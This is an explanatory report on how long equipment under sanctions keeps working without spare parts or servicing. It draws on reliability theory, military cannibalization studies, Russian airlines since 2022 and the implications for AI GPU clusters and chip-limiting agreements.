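# How long installed equipment keeps working when spare parts and servicing are denied

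## What keeps complex equipment running, and what a cutoff removes

Airliners, chipmaking tools and large computers depend on their makers long after delivery. The maker sells replacement parts, sends engineers, issues software updates and, when a design has a flaw, organises the repair of every affected machine. This upkeep makes up roughly 70 percent of a weapon system's total cost, according to *Who Controls the Wrench*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. Sanctions and export controls mostly target new machines, but a government can also forbid a maker to support machines that a state or company already owns.

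The *installed base* is the machines already in place. *Denial* is a cutoff of spare parts, servicing or software support, and *leakage* is whatever parts or services get through anyway. *Attrition* is the permanent loss of working machines over time, through failures that nobody repairs. Owners slow attrition by *cannibalization*, taking working parts from one machine to keep another running.

Cuba's old American cars are a familiar example of equipment kept running after the US trade embargo cut off spare parts from Detroit. Owners took parts from other vehicles and improvised the rest. Ross's *Viva Vintage* describes Fords and Chevrolets with Romanian diesel engines, a brake light patched with red plastic from a drinking glass, and brake fluid made from detergent, rubbing alcohol and tree sap. A genuine Ford gasket brought in by a visitor would instead count as leakage. After more than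 half a century under the embargo, Cuba still had tens of thousands of cars from the 1940s and 1950s, many in daily use as taxis, according to International Business Times' *Cuba's American Classic Cars*.

A 1950s car is easier to keep running without outside support than most complex equipment. A good mechanic can work out how it functions by looking at it, and it can still be driven slowly with a bad part. An airliner can't make up for a bad part by flying slowly, and mechanics can't make a replacement processor from materials on hand.

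### What the maker supplies

A maker's support comes in five kinds:

- replacement parts, for components that break or wear out;
- consumables, which normal running uses up, such as lubricants, filters and process gases;
- trained engineers, who install, calibrate and repair;
- diagnostic software, updates and technical data, including manuals and drawings;
- repair campaigns, in which the maker traces a defect common to many machines, designs a fix and gets it to every owner.

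Chipmaking tools constantly need most of the items on this list. TrendForce, a market research firm, notes that after installation they need regular calibration, fresh consumables, software updates, component repairs and visits from engineers. It expects the loss of that support to reduce efficiency, yield (the share of chips that come out usable) and the share of a plant's capacity in use, which is slower damage than an outright breakdown.

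The European Union's sanctions on Russian aviation show how much of the list a government can cut off by law. The regulation, as reproduced by Better Regulation, bans "overhaul, repair, inspection, replacement, modification or defect rectification" of aircraft and components. It also bans "technical assistance". *EU restrictive measures against Russia*, guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), says this includes training, advice and working knowledge, even when passed on by word of mouth. The sanctions override manufacturers' normal duty to help keep their aircraft safe to fly. A European manufacturer may not send a Russian customer manuals or service bulletins, or let the customer keep access to its technical database.

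Two gaps remain in the cutoff. Airworthiness directives, the regulator's published orders to fix known defects, stay on a public website, and a maker may still receive a Russian airline's incident report if it gives no technical information or advice in return. A Russian owner can therefore learn that a defect exists without getting the parts or instructions to fix it.

### Which of these an owner can replace alone

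Consumables are usually the easiest need to meet after a cutoff, because many have other suppliers and an owner can stockpile them. But when a consumable runs out and has no substitute, all the machines that depend on it stop together, whereas machines that lack parts stop one by one. ABC News' *Cuba's iconic antique cars sit idle* (June 2026) reported that many of Havana's classic cars were at a standstill for lack of fuel under a US energy blockade. Six decades without parts from Detroit had not stopped them.

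Owners can replace engineers, given time. The US military divides maintenance into two levels. Field-level work is inspection, servicing and routine repair, which an owner's staff can learn. Depot-level work is overhaul and rebuilding, which generally requires large industrial facilities, special tools or people with rare experience.

Even a very rich owner can depend on the original maker for depot-level repairs. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), from the audit office of the US Congress, examined five American weapon programmes and found "vendor lock" in all of them, meaning that the military lacked the technical data, or the rights to it, and had to return to the original maker. Maintainers of the F/A-18 fighter had tried for over a decade to buy the data rights for a set of radio-frequency cables. They considered reverse engineering the cables or buying a stock of spares, judged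 both too costly, and took cables from grounded aircraft instead. On one Littoral Combat Ship, a contractor would not finish replacing a crane's hydraulic motor without the motor's maker present. The crew waited two and a half weeks, which shipyard officials called quick. The maker of the ship's engines held all three of the things needed to service them: the spare parts, the special tooling and the data.

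This evidence applies only partly to a sanctioned owner. Some of the obstacles are legal, and a state under sanctions can ignore a contract or a patent. The customer that gave "too costly" as a reason could still wait for the maker, and an owner without that option would be willing to pay more. GAO's five programmes also aren't a typical sample, because it picked them partly for their known problems with data rights. But missing drawings, tools and knowledge of the manufacturing process are not legal problems, and they would be worse for an owner whom the maker won't talk to at all.

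After a cutoff, a machine normally keeps running the software version it has, but it gets no fixes for new faults. If the maker keeps the diagnostic tools or current data on its own systems, as the F-35 fighter's contractors do, the owner loses them on the day access ends.

Repair campaigns look like the hardest kind of support for an owner to replace after a cutoff. A maker finds a common defect by comparing failures across many customers, then uses its design files to change the part and its factory to produce thousands of new ones. A single owner sees only its own failures, and it cannot stockpile parts in advance because nobody knows which one will need replacing.

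### What cannibalization can and can't do

Cannibalization alone does not show that a fleet is collapsing. GAO's *Military Aircraft* (2001) counted about 850,000 cases in the US Navy and Air Force over five years, and the true number was probably higher because units under-reported. The reported cases took 5.3 million extra hours of maintenance. In a normal repair, the mechanic removes the faulty part and installs a new one. In a cannibalization, the mechanic replaces the faulty part with a working one from a second aircraft, then later installs a new part in the second aircraft. This takes at least twice as long and can cause new faults in whatever the mechanic disturbs. Mechanics without working test equipment also swap parts between aircraft to find out which part is faulty.

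Under denial the last step never happens. The donor stays a donor, and the owner is converting machines into parts.

Cannibalization, or taking parts from broken machines to repair others, keeps more equipment running when the machines fail in different ways. If one aircraft has a dead radar and another has cracked landing gear, a mechanic can make one working aircraft from the two, but not if both have the same cracked landing gear. A common-cause defect, meaning a flaw in design or manufacture that makes many units fail in the same period, therefore prevents cannibalization when the owner most needs it.

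### Three ways a machine's life ends

A machine's physical life ends when it breaks or can no longer run safely or precisely enough for its job. Both are forms of attrition. Its economic life ends when newer, better machines replace it because it has become a waste of electricity and floor space, even if it works as well as ever. Economic life is often much shorter than physical life.

Owners partly decide how much safety or precision to give up. An airline can fly an aircraft past an inspection it cannot carry out properly, and a chip plant can accept more spoiled chips. EASA leaves operators responsible for not flying an aircraft whose safety is uncertain. An owner who tolerates more risk will report a longer life for the same hardware, so a count of machines "in service" may include some that have become less safe or precise.

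Economic life causes more confusion, above all for GPUs, the processors that do most of the computation in AI. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains why a GPU eventually stops being worth running even though it still works. A new generation arrives every 12 to 18 months and does more computation per watt, so in a data centre with a fixed power supply, each old chip uses electricity that a new one could turn into several times the revenue. Investors disagree about when an old chip stops being worth running. According to the National Law Review, the investor Michael Burry believes in a replacement cycle of two to three years, while Nvidia, the leading maker, defends accounting lives of four to six. In 2025 Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers and Meta lengthened its own.

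None of those numbers measures how long a GPU lasts before it breaks. They also apply only to owners who can buy the next generation. An owner who can't has reason to keep an old chip for as long as its output is worth more than its running costs, so a sanctioned owner would sensibly keep hardware that an American cloud company scraps. If newer chips reach that owner, from smugglers or domestic factories, it can again make economic sense to replace chips that still work. *In Havana, shiny new cars signal an economic shift* (Peralta, 2026) reports a similar change in Cuba, where new cars are replacing the classic convertibles. A fall in the number of old Chevrolets in Havana is therefore no longer good evidence that they are breaking down.

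### What an AI cluster consists of

An AI cluster is a large set of GPUs wired together to work on one problem. The GPUs sit in servers, or nodes, often eight to a node, along with ordinary processors, memory, fans and power supplies. Network cards, cables, optical transceivers and switches connect the nodes. For example, the cluster in the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), which describes a small Chinese language model, has several thousand GPUs on a fast network and software that screens out faulty machines before each large job. A cluster also needs a cooling plant and an electricity supply. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, equate 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100s, Nvidia's standard AI processor of a few years ago. A GPU is useless without all this equipment and, as Princeton CITP adds, without people who know how to run it.

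Denial would affect some of these components more than others. Many companies make pumps, fans and transformers, but a replacement H100 can only come from Nvidia's supply chain, through sales or smuggling. The smuggling is substantial, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that it had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power into China by the end of 2025.

One training job can need thousands of GPUs at once, partly for memory but mainly for speed. Llama 3 405B, a language model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). At two bytes each, they fill about 810 gigabytes, and an H100 GPU holds 80. Meta trained the model on 16,000 H100s, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of hardware faults. A single H100 would need more than 2,300 years to do what 16,000 do in 54 days.

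Each GPU in such a job computes its share of a step, exchanges results with the others and waits for them before starting the next step. *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on locating faults in these jobs, points out that one slow or dead component can therefore leave many healthy processors idle. But operators have become good at removing the bad node and restarting from a saved state. A recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95 to 97 percent of its time on useful training, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026).

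An interruption is a fault that stops a job, while a permanent failure leaves a part unusable until someone repairs or replaces it. Counting interruptions as permanent failures makes clusters seem to wear out much faster than they do. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that moves data between GPUs, cites an estimate that in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the first failure of a link from a network card to a switch would probably come within half an hour, even if each link ran five years on average before failing. At that rate about 55 links fail a day, which is enough to disrupt a job constantly but is only one link in 1,800. These failures cause no attrition as long as a technician can swap the cable or transceiver, but otherwise the losses accumulate at a rate that simple formulas can project.

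The relevant measure for a cluster is thus whether it still *operates at scale*, meaning that a stated share of its original GPUs can still work together on one large job. A cluster can lose that ability while most of its GPUs still work, for instance because its network has deteriorated. Those GPUs could still train smaller models or answer users' requests.

### Why the lifetime matters

How long equipment runs without outside parts or servicing determines how quickly sanctions take effect. The March text of the US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would require American agencies to press allied governments to make the servicing of chipmaking equipment at listed plants subject to licences, with a policy of denial. It was still a bill in October, when IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported that it would bar ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines,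 from selling or servicing machines in China. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the central disagreement, in which supporters expect tools that stop working to stay out of service, while sceptics expect Chinese engineers to learn the work in time and to fit domestic parts.

Both could be right, on different timescales. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025), a theoretical economics study, observes that the short-run and long-run effects of sanctions can differ dramatically, depending on how well the target can reallocate resources. When parts and servicing are denied, the target has until its machines wear out to train engineers and find other parts. Machines that last ten years give it ten years to do this, but if they last only eighteen months, it probably won't have enough time.

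How long chips last without spare parts also matters for an international agreement to limit AI development. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into keeping monitored chips within the rules, stopping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. They consider the controls on monitored and new chips technically feasible today, since so few companies can make the chips. Finding hidden chips is harder. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company; of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China without identifying an owner. A failure to find hidden chips would correct itself if they died within two years without parts, but not if they lasted ten. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, counts a broken chip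 as working until inspectors certify its destruction. This is prudent, because a chip reported as broken may be repairable or still work.

There seems to be no public record of a large AI cluster going through years of complete denial, so the evidence has to come from related cases. Reliability theory describes how equipment declines over time, given a failure rate. The records of Russian airlines since 2022 and of Iran's American-built aircraft after 1979 show how owners respond to actual denial, over a few years and over decades respectively. Chinese chip plants offer evidence on how much precision machines depend on their makers' engineers. Failure logs from GPU clusters cover the relevant hardware, but the operators were repairing it throughout. Titan and Cheyenne, two American supercomputers that their operators could not fully repair, are closer to the situation of a sanctioned cluster,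 as are AI processors that already run without their maker's support. The computer records deserve more weight on how often GPUs fail, while the aircraft cases are a better guide to how long a determined owner can make the remaining equipment last.

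## Calculating how fast an unrepaired stock of machines shrinks

The simplest projection of attrition uses only the failure rate, the share of working machines that fail per unit of time. Operators usually quote an annualized failure rate, the share of units that would fail in a year at the observed rate. If 20 of 4,800 GPUs fail in a month, the annualized failure rate is 5 percent. The mean time between failures is the average running time from one failure to the next. If the failure rate is constant, this is one divided by the rate, so a single GPU that fails at 5 percent a year has a mean time between failures of 20 years. A group of 8,000 such GPUs has 400 failures a year, or one every 22 hours.

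The group initially has one failure every 22 hours, which is equivalent to an average of twenty years between failures for each GPU. If that rate per GPU never changed, the group would take almost 14 years to lose half its GPUs. But the twenty-year figure is based on only one month of failure counts and assumes a constant rate, so it does not mean that a GPU will run for twenty years.

### When the failure rate stays constant

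Let N be the number of machines still working and r the failure rate. If nobody repairs anything, the stock shrinks in proportion to what is left of it:

dN/dt = -rN

If machines fail at a constant annual rate r and none are repaired, the share still working after t years is exp(-rt). At 5 percent a year, about 95 percent of the GPUs still work after one year, 90 percent after two and 78 percent after five. The surviving share falls to s after -ln(s)/r years. A stock that fails at 5 percent a year reaches 80 percent after about four and a half years, and one that fails at 10 percent takes half as long.

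A constant failure rate implies that machines don't age, so a GPU that has run for three years is as likely to survive the next year as a new one. This is a fair approximation when failures come from random shocks, but not when they come from worn fans and bearings or metal fatigue.

### Early defects and wear-out

Engineers often draw the failure rate over a machine's life as a bathtub-shaped curve. It starts high while units with manufacturing defects fail, settles at a low level, and climbs again as parts wear out.

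The failure rate can fall at the start even if no individual machine improves with age. Ross (1974) points out in *Multicomponent Reliability Systems* that a mixture of units, each with its own constant failure rate, has a falling failure rate overall. The weaker units fail first, so the remaining ones are more reliable on average. Suppose 5 percent of a batch has a defect that causes failure after one year on average, while the rest fail at 2 percent a year. The batch loses about 5 percent of its units in the first year and about 3 percent of the remainder in the second.

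The usual formula for a changing failure rate is the Weibull distribution, in which the share of machines surviving to time t is exp(-(t/L)^b). L sets the time scale. The failure rate falls over time if b is below 1, stays constant if b is 1, and rises if b is above 1. In *Simulation model for the study of maintenance actions*, Diaz, Muñoz-Añasco and colleagues (2023) draw the lifetimes of parts in a simulated fleet from a version with a third parameter, the length of an initial period in which nothing fails.

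The table shows three stocks of new machines that each lose about 5 percent in their first year.

| Share still working after | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling rate (b = 0.5) | 95% | 93% | 89% | 85% |
| Constant rate (b = 1) | 95% | 90% | 78% | 61% |
| Rising rate (b = 2) | 95% | 82% | 29% | under 1% |

A failure rate measured over one year on new hardware is therefore a poor guide to the rate in the fifth year. Survival also depends on how old the equipment is when denial begins. If the stock with the rising failure rate is three years old at the cutoff, only 45 percent of it survives another two years, compared with 82 percent if it is new. A three-year-old stock with the falling rate retains 98 percent of its machines over the same period, because most of the weak units have already failed.

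### Machines that need all their parts

A machine that stops when any one of its parts stops is called a series system. If the parts fail independently, the chance that all of them survive is the product of their separate chances. Multiplying exponentials adds the rates:

exp(-r1 t) × exp(-r2 t) = exp(-(r1 + r2) t)

The machine's failure rate is therefore the sum of its parts' failure rates. Ross shows that the average running time of a series system is one divided by this sum even when the parts' lifetimes follow other distributions, but only in the long run and if someone repairs each part that fails. Without repairs, the machine's failure rate at any moment is still the sum of its parts' rates, but that sum changes as the parts age.

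Suppose a cluster has 1,000 nodes with eight GPUs each, and 5 percent of GPUs fail per year (an illustrative figure, not a measurement). A node that needs all eight GPUs then fails at a rate of 40 percent a year, so it lasts two and a half years on average, compared with twenty years for a single GPU. After two years, exp(-0.8), or about 45 percent, of the nodes are still intact.

Complex machines seem fragile partly because every part is required to work. Here, 90 percent of the GPUs still work, but more than 3,600 of them are stuck in broken nodes, most of which have only one dead GPU. If the owner's software can use a node with seven working GPUs, about 83 percent of the nodes still count as working without any repairs.

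### With free swapping, the scarcest part sets the limit

The stranded GPUs can also be moved to other machines. *Cannibalization in multicomponent systems and the theory of reliability* (Hirsch, Meisner and Boll, 1968) provided the model that later work builds on. *The reliability of multicomponent systems subject to cannibalization* (Simon, 1972) describes the model as follows. When a part fails and no spare is left, the owner takes a part of the same type from wherever its absence does the least harm. In a fleet of identical machines, this means concentrating the missing parts in as few machines as possible.

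The condition of the fleet then depends on how many parts of each type still work, and no longer on which machines the failures happened to hit. Hirsch and colleagues called their central assumption the "minimum condition". Mangara (2015), in *On Some Methods of Reliability Improvement of Engineering Systems*, explains it as the assumption that a single type of component determines the performance of the whole system. For identical machines, the formula is:

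working machines = min(n1/k1, n2/k2, ...), rounded down

Here n1 is the number of working parts of the first type and k1 is the number of them each machine needs, and so on for the other types. If the owner can swap parts freely between machines and each part type has a constant failure rate, the share of a large fleet that can be kept complete after time t is exp(-rt), where r is the highest failure rate of any part type. Without swapping, r is the sum of the failure rates of all the parts in a machine.

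In the example cluster, about 7,240 GPUs still work after two years, enough to fill about 90 percent of the nodes. If each node also needs a network card, and the cards fail at 10 percent a year, only about 82 percent of the cards survive two years, so the owner can complete only that share of the nodes.

| Share of nodes complete after | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
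| GPUs only, no swapping | 67% | 45% | 30% | 14% |
| GPUs only, free swapping | 95% | 90% | 86% | 78% |
| GPUs and network card, no swapping | 61% | 37% | 22% | 8% |
| GPUs and network card, free swapping | 90% | 82% | 74% | 61% |

With cards included, the cluster falls below 80 percent of its nodes after about five months without swapping and about 27 months with it.

Parts that get past sanctions restore nodes only if they are the scarcest kind. After two years the owner has GPUs for 904 nodes but network cards for only 818, so almost 700 good GPUs sit idle. Smuggling in 86 network cards would restore 86 nodes, but the same number of GPUs would restore none. If sanctions kept out GPUs but let ordinary network cards through, the number of working nodes would fall at the slower rate set by GPU failures.

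Small fleets of complicated machines do worse than these percentages suggest. If ten aircraft each have 100 different essential parts, and each part has a 10 percent chance of having failed, then on average nine of the ten parts of each type still work. The owner can swap parts between aircraft, but the type with the most failures limits how many can be completed. With 100 types, the most likely outcome is six complete aircraft. Without swapping, probably none would be complete. In a cluster of 1,000 nodes with few part types, chance shifts the result by only a percent or two.

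### Parts that nobody can move

In practice, parts can't always be swapped freely between machines, and Simon's contribution was to allow for restrictions on swapping. *A Model to Study* (Hoover, Jondrow and colleagues, 2002), a paper on cannibalization for the US Navy, cites an earlier estimate that about 25 percent of the parts in an F-16 fighter are hard to cannibalize, compared with only about ten items in the A-10 attack aircraft.

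The formula can handle this if parts that nobody can separate are counted as a single part, with a failure rate equal to the sum of their rates. For example, if technicians could not remove single GPUs from a shared circuit board, the board with its eight GPUs would fail at a rate of 40 percent a year. Swapping whole boards would leave the owner with 45 percent of the machines working after two years, no better than without swapping. An owner who can work on smaller components can salvage more from the same broken machines. This ability depends on tools and skills, so it can improve during a long cutoff.

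*Generalized multicomponent systems under cannibalization* (Hochberg, 1973) extends the theory to partly working components, by allowing parts to have several levels of performance. A GPU that is stable only at a lower speed would be an example.

According to *Estimating Aircraft Recoverable Spares Requirements with Cannibalization of Designated Items* (Gaver, Isaacson and Abell, 1993), the US Air Force counted on swapping parts between aircraft when it calculated its war stocks of spares, but not its routine stocks. For the war stocks, it designated which parts were relatively easy to swap. Gaver and colleagues found that extending this designated swapping to the routine stocks would allow smaller safety stocks without reducing the availability of aircraft.

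### How long a stock of spares lasts

Spares delay the decline. While they last, the number of parts in use stays at N and about Nr fail each year, so S spares last S/(Nr) years on average. The example cluster uses up 100 network cards a year, so 200 spares last about two years, and the number of working cards starts to fall two years later than it would without them. After five years the owner has cards for about 74 percent of the nodes instead of 61 percent. A year's supply of spare GPUs would be 400, or 5 percent of those installed.

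These are averages, and an owner who stocks only the average number of spares needed runs out early about half the time. If failures are independent and arrive at a constant rate, their number follows the Poisson distribution. When the owner expects m failures, the chance of exactly k is exp(-m) m^k / k!, and the standard deviation is the square root of m. For 100 expected card failures, the standard deviation is 10, and a stock of 120 cards is enough about 98 percent of the time.

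Rarely needed parts require proportionally larger reserves. If an owner expects one failure a year, a single spare falls short in 26 percent of years, and covering 98 percent of years takes three spares, triple the average need. Even then, with 100 different part types that each have a 98 percent chance of not running out, the chance that none of them runs out is only 13 percent. Even a well-stocked owner should therefore expect an early shortage of some part, which is when cannibalization starts.

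Ordinary stocks are also far too small for a cutoff, because they only have to last until the next delivery. In a worked example by Hoover and colleagues, a squadron finds 75 percent of the parts it needs in its local store and waits five days on average for the others. To keep 60 percent of its aircraft fully ready, it needs about 6.8 cannibalizations per 100 flight hours, each taking a part from a grounded aircraft. As the wait for deliveries grows without limit, the rate rises to 12.5, because mechanics have to cannibalize for every part the store lacks. If the store is empty as well, the same formula gives 50, or one for every failure. The model assumes a steady supply of grounded aircraft to take parts from, which the squadron would not have for long at that rate.

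Forecasts of demand for spare parts can also be wrong. GAO's 2001 study of American military aircraft describes a skid detector on the C-5 transport whose failures rose by 50 percent. The Air Force used up all its spares before it could order more. With a 50 percent rise in failures, a stock meant to last three years would last two.

### What swapping costs

The formula for free swapping assumes that moving a part between machines takes no time and does no harm. Military experience contradicts both assumptions. In fiscal year 2000, each cannibalization added about 7.2 hours of maintenance in the Air Force and 5.2 in the Navy. Mechanics removed or installed one component of the EA-6B, an electronic warfare aircraft, 16 times in six days on four aircraft.

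Fisher and Brennan (1986), in *The performance of cannibalization policies in a maintenance system*, simulated how cannibalization and repair compete for mechanics' time. Cannibalizing whenever possible performed poorly unless the mechanics had a lot of free time or swaps were very quick compared with repairs. The best policies allowed a swap only when it was relatively quick or didn't delay the repair of parts. They concluded that models with unlimited swapping may be unrealistic. But their mechanics could repair failed parts, which a sanctioned owner may be unable to do, so the result applies only partly to such an owner.

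Labour looks like a minor constraint for a cluster. The example cluster has at most 400 GPU failures and 100 card failures a year. Even if each swap took the Air Force's figure of 7.2 hours, all 500 would take 3,600 hours, roughly a year's work for two full-time technicians.

Damage done during maintenance could matter more. GAO reports that removing a cockpit gauge also means removing its wiring harness, and that doing this several times wears out the wiring, which then needs replacing too. *Evaluating the impact of cannibalization on fleet performance* (2006), another simulation study, found that maintenance damage can reduce the benefit of cannibalization and drastically raise costs.

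The effect of damage done during swaps depends on which part breaks. If one swap in ten ruins the GPU that the technician is moving, the effective failure rate of GPUs rises from 5 to about 5.6 percent a year. After two years, the owner can fill 89 percent of the nodes with GPUs instead of 90 percent. If one GPU swap in ten breaks the node's network card instead, the loss is larger. Each node needs about 0.4 GPU swaps a year, so cards fail at 14 percent a year instead of 10, and the share of complete nodes after two years drops from 82 to 76 percent.

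GAO notes that used parts can also fail sooner than new ones. Diaz and colleagues warn against moving the same component repeatedly or installing one near the end of its life. When spare parts are denied, however, a used part is often the only one available. In Diaz and colleagues' simulation, cannibalization kept availability acceptable even when critical spares were short.

The best direct evidence for the net benefit of cannibalization is a 1987 experiment, which GAO cites from a later Army study. When the US Army made helicopter units stop cannibalizing, their readiness rates fell by more than 25 percent. The rates recovered when the units started again. The Army never repeated the experiment. The units were still receiving new parts, so the effect could well be larger where parts are denied.

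GAO also found four F/A-18 fighters that had lost many of their parts and had not flown for between 903 and 1,756 days. Reassembling one would cost about $568,000, not counting the missing parts. This is wasteful for an air force that can buy spares, but under the theory of Hirsch and colleagues, an owner who can't should strip a few machines completely to keep the others whole.

### Failures that are not independent

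All the formulas so far, for whole machines and for spares, assume that one failure doesn't make another more likely. In practice, machines share power supplies, cooling, operators and designs, so their failures can be linked. Some links don't increase the damage. If a cooling fault destroys all eight GPUs in one node, the owner loses one node, whereas eight failures spread at random would probably disable eight nodes. If the owner can freely swap working GPUs between nodes, the loss is about the same in both cases.

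A common-cause defect is much more dangerous than independent failures because swapping parts between machines can't make up for it. The same problem affects backup systems. If three pumps each have a 1 percent chance of failing independently, all three fail together once in a million cases. Adding a one-in-a-thousand chance of a design flaw that stops all three makes total failure about a thousand times likelier. Nuclear safety researchers call failures with a shared cause common-mode failures, and *The Effect of a Certain Class of Potential Common Mode Failures* (Apostolakis, 1975) was an early study of them.

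In 1999, mechanics overhauling a US Army Chinook transport helicopter found a cracked gear in its transmission. The Army grounded the entire Chinook fleet in August until it could replace the gears. Transmissions were already in short supply, and 75 were still on back order in March 2001, 19 months later, even though nobody was denying the Army parts. If it had been denied them, the Army would have had to make the gears itself, find a way to tell good ones from bad, or accept the risk of flying.

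Average failure rates hide this kind of risk. In the earlier example of a cluster with GPUs and network cards, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the network cards have a hidden flaw that makes four-fifths of them fail within two years. The expected share of complete nodes after two years is then about 75 percent, but an actual cluster would have either 82 percent if the cards are sound or 16 percent if they are flawed. A larger stock of spares helps with random failures, but not with the flaw if the spares come from the same batch.

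The chance of such a defect is hard to estimate from failure records. Records from a fleet without one understate the failure rate to expect in the next fleet, while records from a fleet that had one overstate the attrition of sound machines. Flaws have had time to appear in a design that has run for years in many places, so an owner cut off with a mature model probably faces less of this risk than one with the newest generation.

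## Russian airlines under sanctions since 2022

Within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western manufacturers stopped supporting most of Russia's airline fleet. Russian operators were using 1,290 civil aircraft at the time, according to *Turbulent Times*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary (Dagaeva 2023). Foreign companies had built 70 percent of them, and those aircraft carried 95 percent of the country's air traffic.

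Russian airlines leased many of these jets from foreign owners. The owners impounded 77 of them abroad, and Russia re-registered the rest at home and kept them. That left about 825 foreign aircraft, close to the passenger fleet of 817 that Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Flying blind* (2023) reports for April 2022.

An impounded jet is a loss to the airline but does not count as attrition, because nothing on it broke. In November 2026, BlackSeaNews' *Власти разрешили авиакомпаниям еще 2 года не отдавать иностранным владельцам Boeing* reported that Russian airlines had 515 jets on foreign lease in February 2022 and that 407 remain. The missing 108 can't all be counted as attrition either, because they include jets that lessors seized and others that airlines returned or bought.

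Airbus announced in March 2022 that it had suspended support services and spare parts (Varon, Matthews and colleagues, 2025, *Boeing and Airbus shipments passed on to Russia via India, despite sanctions*). Boeing has supplied no parts, maintenance or technical support since early 2022, according to *Russian airlines continue operations with western-made fleet* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre).

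The engine makers' withdrawal matters at least as much. Pratt & Whitney cannot legally service the engines it built for Russia's newest Airbuses. Even the Superjet 100, a regional jet that Russia assembles itself, has an engine developed jointly with a French company. Komersant Ukrainian's *The aviation crisis in Russia* reports that the Russian partner refuses to take responsibility for the engine's design, so nobody in Russia can give it a major overhaul.

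### Forecasts and outcomes

Most early forecasts were far too pessimistic. Wilson Center's *The Russian Aviation Industry Two Years after the Sanctions* reports that many people expected a general grounding soon after the cutoff. In UNITED24 Media's *India Tied to Supply Chains Sending Sanctioned Aircraft Parts to Russia*, Alexander Lanetsky, who runs a Lithuanian aviation consultancy, mentions forecasts that Russian aircraft would last two to three months.

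In 2022 an unnamed person at Russia's Transport Ministry told the newspaper Kommersant that airlines might have to ground half to two-thirds of their aircraft by 2025 and strip them for parts. The ministry's own base case, however, was that at least 70 percent of foreign-made aircraft would still be flying at the end of 2025, Air Freight News reported. The ministry was drawing up a plan that called for 627 billion roubles ($8.6 billion), which gave it a reason to describe the problem as serious but solvable with money.

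Rostec, the state-owned manufacturer, called the loss of foreign aircraft "irreversible" in a statement quoted by Fortune (2022). Rostec wanted to build 1,000 replacement aircraft by 2030, so it would gain if people believed the Boeings and Airbuses were finished.

Stewart, Sargent and Franzoni, analysts at the consultancy Oliver Wyman, were more cautious. *Ukraine Sanctions Stifle Russia's Commercial Aviation* projected that the fleet would be 25 percent smaller in 2033 than in January 2022. Oliver Wyman has less reason than the others to exaggerate in either direction because it sells forecasts and advice to airlines and repair companies.

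Ukrainian intelligence made the most drastic of the later forecasts, estimating that Russia's fleet could shrink by more than half by 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in showing that sanctions work. The same article puts the Western-made fleet of early 2022 at 1,500 to 1,800 aircraft, more than Dagaeva's total for all types, so its numbers deserve little weight.

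In June 2026 Russia's largest airlines were still flying 81 percent of their aircraft. This figure is consistent with the ministry's base case and rules out the forecasts of a quick collapse. Oliver Wyman's projection covers another seven years.

One reason for the error is that the airlines began with more aircraft than they needed, because they had lost most of their international routes. Stewart and colleagues found that the fleet in service shrank by 17 percent in 2022 and the number of wide-body jets, used mainly on long routes, by 48 percent. They attribute the fall in wide-bodies to lost business, not breakdowns. The fleet also flew almost 28 percent fewer hours than in 2019, which reduced the need for maintenance and left idle jets to take parts from.

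Not every aircraft type had this slack. Guillaume Faury, the chief executive of Airbus, said that Russian airlines flew the company's jets more in the second half of 2022 than before the pandemic. By 2026, according to UNITED24 Media, seat capacity was back at its 2021 level of 122 million. Low use can therefore explain the first year after the cutoff better than the fourth.

### The count of June 2026

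Kommersant's *Великий почин* (2026) gives the most detailed public count, using the tracking service Flightradar24 and other data to identify aircraft that were not flying on 28 June. At eleven airlines that carry over 90 percent of Russia's passengers, 130 of 673 aircraft (19.3 percent) were idle. People in the industry told the paper that up to 10 percent is normal in summer because of planned maintenance. The breakdown below comes from BlackSeaNews' *Каждый пятый самолет крупнейших российских авиакомпаний не выходит в рейс*, whose fleet figures add up to 671 aircraft rather than 673.

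| Airline | Fleet | Idle | Share idle | Main types affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azur Air | 23 | 17 | 74% | various, with engine problems |
| Nordwind | 27 | 12 | 44% | half are Airbus A330s and Boeing 777s |
| S7 | 104 | 33 | 32% | 32 of the A320neo family |
| Smartavia | 13 | 3 | 23% | two A320neos |
| Azimut | 19 | 4 | 21% | Superjets |
| Ural Airlines | 51 | 10 | 20% | eight A321neos |
| Red Wings | 26 | 5 | 19% | Superjets and Boeing 777s |
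| Utair | 59 | 9 | 15% | includes all three Boeing 767s |
| Aeroflot Group (three airlines) | 349 | 37 | 11% | Superjets and wide-bodies |

Aeroflot Group was close to normal, while the other eight airlines had 29 percent of their aircraft grounded. Dagaeva had expected large carriers with young fleets, skilled staff and their own technical centres to last longest, and Aeroflot fits that description. S7 also has many young aircraft but did badly because its newest type has the engine problem.

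If it is normal for 10 percent of the fleet to be idle, about 67 of the 130 idle aircraft would have been idle without sanctions, leaving an excess of about 63. The excess is concentrated in two aircraft types and one airline. Adding up the entries for each airline gives 45 idle A320neo-family jets, 24 idle Superjets out of 117, and another 17 idle aircraft at Azur Air. Only 44 of the roughly 490 other aircraft were idle, 27 of them wide-bodies. That is 9 percent, which is within the normal range. The older Airbus A320s and Boeing 737s that do most of Russia's flying were hardly affected.

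A count like this can miss aircraft that airlines have removed from their fleets. Odessa Journal, citing the head of Russia's aviation agency, reports that the country lost nearly 60 aircraft in 2024, some in accidents and others because airlines could not repair them. Operators of all kinds were left with 1,138 planes.

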